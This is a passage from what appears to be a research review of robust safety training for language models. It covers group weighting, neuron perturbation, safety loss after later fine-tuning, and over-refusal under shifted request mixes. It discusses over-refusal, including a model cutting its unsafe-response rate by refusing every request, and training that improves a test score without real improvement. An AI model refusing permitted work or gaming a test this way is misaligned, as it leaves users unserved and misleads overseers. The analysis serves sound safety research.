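| Full method | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

Group weights alone hardly helped the worst group, even when only the group proportions changed. On a small Llama model, they also changed results by less than a point in every test. Most of the improvement on Qwen came from slightly changing the prompts. These results are discouraging for using group weights alone, although the clusters may not have differed much in size or difficulty.

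Small differences in the table mean little. Changing the proportions of groups shouldn't affect accuracy within a group, yet the full method's worst-group accuracy fell from 85.1% to 81.7% in the test that changed them. Chance or some other difference between the test sets probably explains the drop. The wording test replaced words with synonyms, a much milder change than a new language or a longer conversation.

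Both papers prove that their methods approach the best robust solution as the data grows, but only for a simplified model. The bound on the error in the parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. In *TPO*, the bound depends on the size of the smallest group, so a developer whose smallest group has 50 self-harm examples would need 800. For ordinary preference training, Xu and colleagues' bound shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many examples. They leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

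### Do safety gains carry over to other tests?

Yang and colleagues measured safety directly. Their method builds on the observation that a small part of a model accounts for most of its safe behaviour. They train a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe responses using the model's internal activity, then find the 1% of neurons that best match what the classifier learned. At regular intervals during training, they temporarily shift those neurons' parameters in the direction that most increases the loss, then update the model to reduce the loss under that shift. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* used a similar perturbation but applied it to all the parameters.

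The method aims to keep a model's behaviour safe under small internal changes, without simulating new prompts, in the hope that the model will also cope with unfamiliar requests. To test whether it does, Yang and colleagues trained models on one safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and tested them on four others. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over two automated judges.

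| Training | Same dataset | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary preference training | 20.5 | 22.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Geometry control | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Safety carried over almost completely to the four datasets with every method, including ordinary preference training. This suggests that the datasets weren't very different from the training data, at least in ways that affect the model's behavior. They do include adversarial and indirect requests, but the experiment didn't vary language or conversation length. The results are also averages for each dataset, so they can't show whether safety carried over as well for categories with few training examples as for common ones.

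Most of the improvement over ordinary preference training comes from Dr. DPO, an earlier method that applies distributionally robust optimization to noisy preference data. This improvement may come more from handling bad labels well than from emphasizing hard or rare examples.

Geometry control by itself had a much smaller effect. When Yang and colleagues added it to ordinary preference training, unsafe responses on the four other datasets fell from 28.8% to 26.3% according to one judge and from 16.9% to 14.1% according to the other. Shifting randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. On the original dataset, the two judges disagreed about whether geometry control helped at all. The researchers therefore argue that the effect may be specific to shifted data, but it is under three percentage points and could vary between training runs. Geometry control also made training the Llama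 model take about twice as long, 89 minutes instead of 46.

### When someone fine-tunes the model later

Later fine-tuning changes the model, so a guarantee about the original model's loss no longer applies. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) show in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* how much a model's safety after fine-tuning can depend on the amount of safety data in its earlier training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions mixed with different numbers of safety examples, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets, general instructions or summaries of chat conversations. The table shows the model's harmfulness score, in percent.

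| Safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| 5,000, chosen at random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| About 7,700 (all) | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |

The model with 1,000 safety examples started out far safer than the one with none, but fine-tuning on general instructions erased the difference. With 5,000 examples, part of the benefit remained after the same fine-tuning. A model might likewise forget a category with 50 examples especially easily, but the experiment varied the total amount of safety data, not the size of one category. It also doesn't show whether repeating examples would help as much as adding new ones.

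The content of the examples mattered too. Choosing the 5,000 examples that least resembled the later fine-tuning data gave a score of 39.7% after fine-tuning on general instructions, compared with 44.7% for the 5,000 that resembled it most. With 1,000 examples the pattern was less clear, because a random selection did worse than either.

Sabbaghi and colleagues try to make safety training last whatever the customer does afterwards. They assume that fine-tuning changes the model's responses only moderately, and they look for a model whose reward would stay high after the most damaging change of that size. This max-min problem turns out to have a simple form. For a reward $r$, training maximizes

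$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_y\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

minus the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is one of the model's responses to it, and a smaller $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on bad responses.

Suppose one model always gets a reward of 0.9 on a prompt, while another gets 1 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time. Both average 0.9, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ the consistent model scores 0.9 and the other scores only 0.45. The penalty makes sense because later fine-tuning could easily make the bad response more common.

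The method still takes an ordinary average over prompts, so if self-harm makes up 0.5% of the training prompts, it makes up 0.5% of the objective, however badly the model handles it. A developer would have to combine the method with upsampling or category weights to favour a rare category.

The researchers gave a Mistral and a Qwen model safety training on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either this method or group relative policy optimization, the standard algorithm it modifies. They then fine-tuned both versions on general instructions or school maths. The paper's graphs show that, over three runs, the new method kept refusal rates on harmful requests higher and harmfulness scores lower than the standard algorithm did. The maths test is more independent because the researchers chose $\lambda$ based on safety after fine-tuning on the general instructions.

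The models stayed safe while still learning the new task. After the maths fine-tuning, the Mistral model scored 56.2% on maths with the new method and 55.5% with the standard one. When the later training instead used reinforcement learning to make replies more helpful, every version became less safe. Smaller values of $\lambda$ preserved more safety but reduced helpfulness somewhat.

In a separate experiment outside safety, models trained to solve maths problems scored 73% before learning to write code. Afterwards, the standard version scored 42.3%, while the new method scored 64.5% at its best setting and between 44.5% and 63.1% at the other six. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* used group DRO to pursue the same goal for safety, though its groups weren't harm categories.

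### When the rules change

A new clause has no training examples at first, so it adds nothing to the loss regardless of its weight. The model must rely on what it learned from other clauses, which left two safety classifiers about 12 points worse at catching violations of a clause they had never learned.

A new clause can also change the right response to old requests. Suppose 20 of the 50 self-harm examples answer worried parents with only a crisis number, and a new clause says the model should also answer a worried parent's question in full. Those 20 examples now teach the wrong response, and a weight of 10 makes the model learn it more firmly. *TPO*'s allowance for changed preferences wouldn't help much, because a $\rho$ of 0.05 covers a 5% chance of a flipped label and this clause affects 40% of the category. The developer has to rewrite the 20 examples.

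Training on new examples doesn't always improve behaviour in new situations either. Anthropic found that training on dilemmas like those in a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate automated audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs improved results even on tests that looked quite different from the training data. A developer who writes self-harm examples that closely match the test prompts could therefore improve the score while making the test less useful for detecting problems.

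Yang and colleagues' results seem more encouraging. Safety training on one dataset worked almost equally well on four others, though none of their models had more than 8 billion parameters. The two findings are compatible if those datasets mostly contain the kinds of harmful request that were in the training data. Synonyms and new lists of harmful questions are fairly small shifts. The shift is much larger when a model acts as an agent, or when a user mentions an overdose halfway through a conversation about homework. For shifts like these, Anthropic's finding is probably the better guide, and a developer should test whether a gain on self-harm prompts carries over.

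### Does over-refusal change too?

A shift in the mix of requests can increase over-refusal even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of borderline-safe prompts about self-harm, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. If these prompts make up 2% of requests to a general chatbot, those refusals affect 0.2% of all requests. In a hospital where the prompts make up 30% of requests, the figure is 3%.

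Group DRO doesn't limit false refusals if all its categories contain only harmful requests. Adding borderline-safe prompts as a category would extend the guarantee to changes in how common those prompts are. The guarantee still wouldn't cover new wording, which could be a serious gap because false refusals often depend on particular words.

None of the four papers on robust training reports an over-refusal rate on shifted data. Sabbaghi and colleagues come closest, because they took their 1,000 harmless training prompts from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and the models' helpfulness on such prompts rose slightly during safety training. But they don't report how often the models refused harmless requests after the later fine-tuning. The lack of an over-refusal rate matters more for Yang and colleagues' results, because a model could get below their 1.4% rate of unsafe responses by refusing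 every request.
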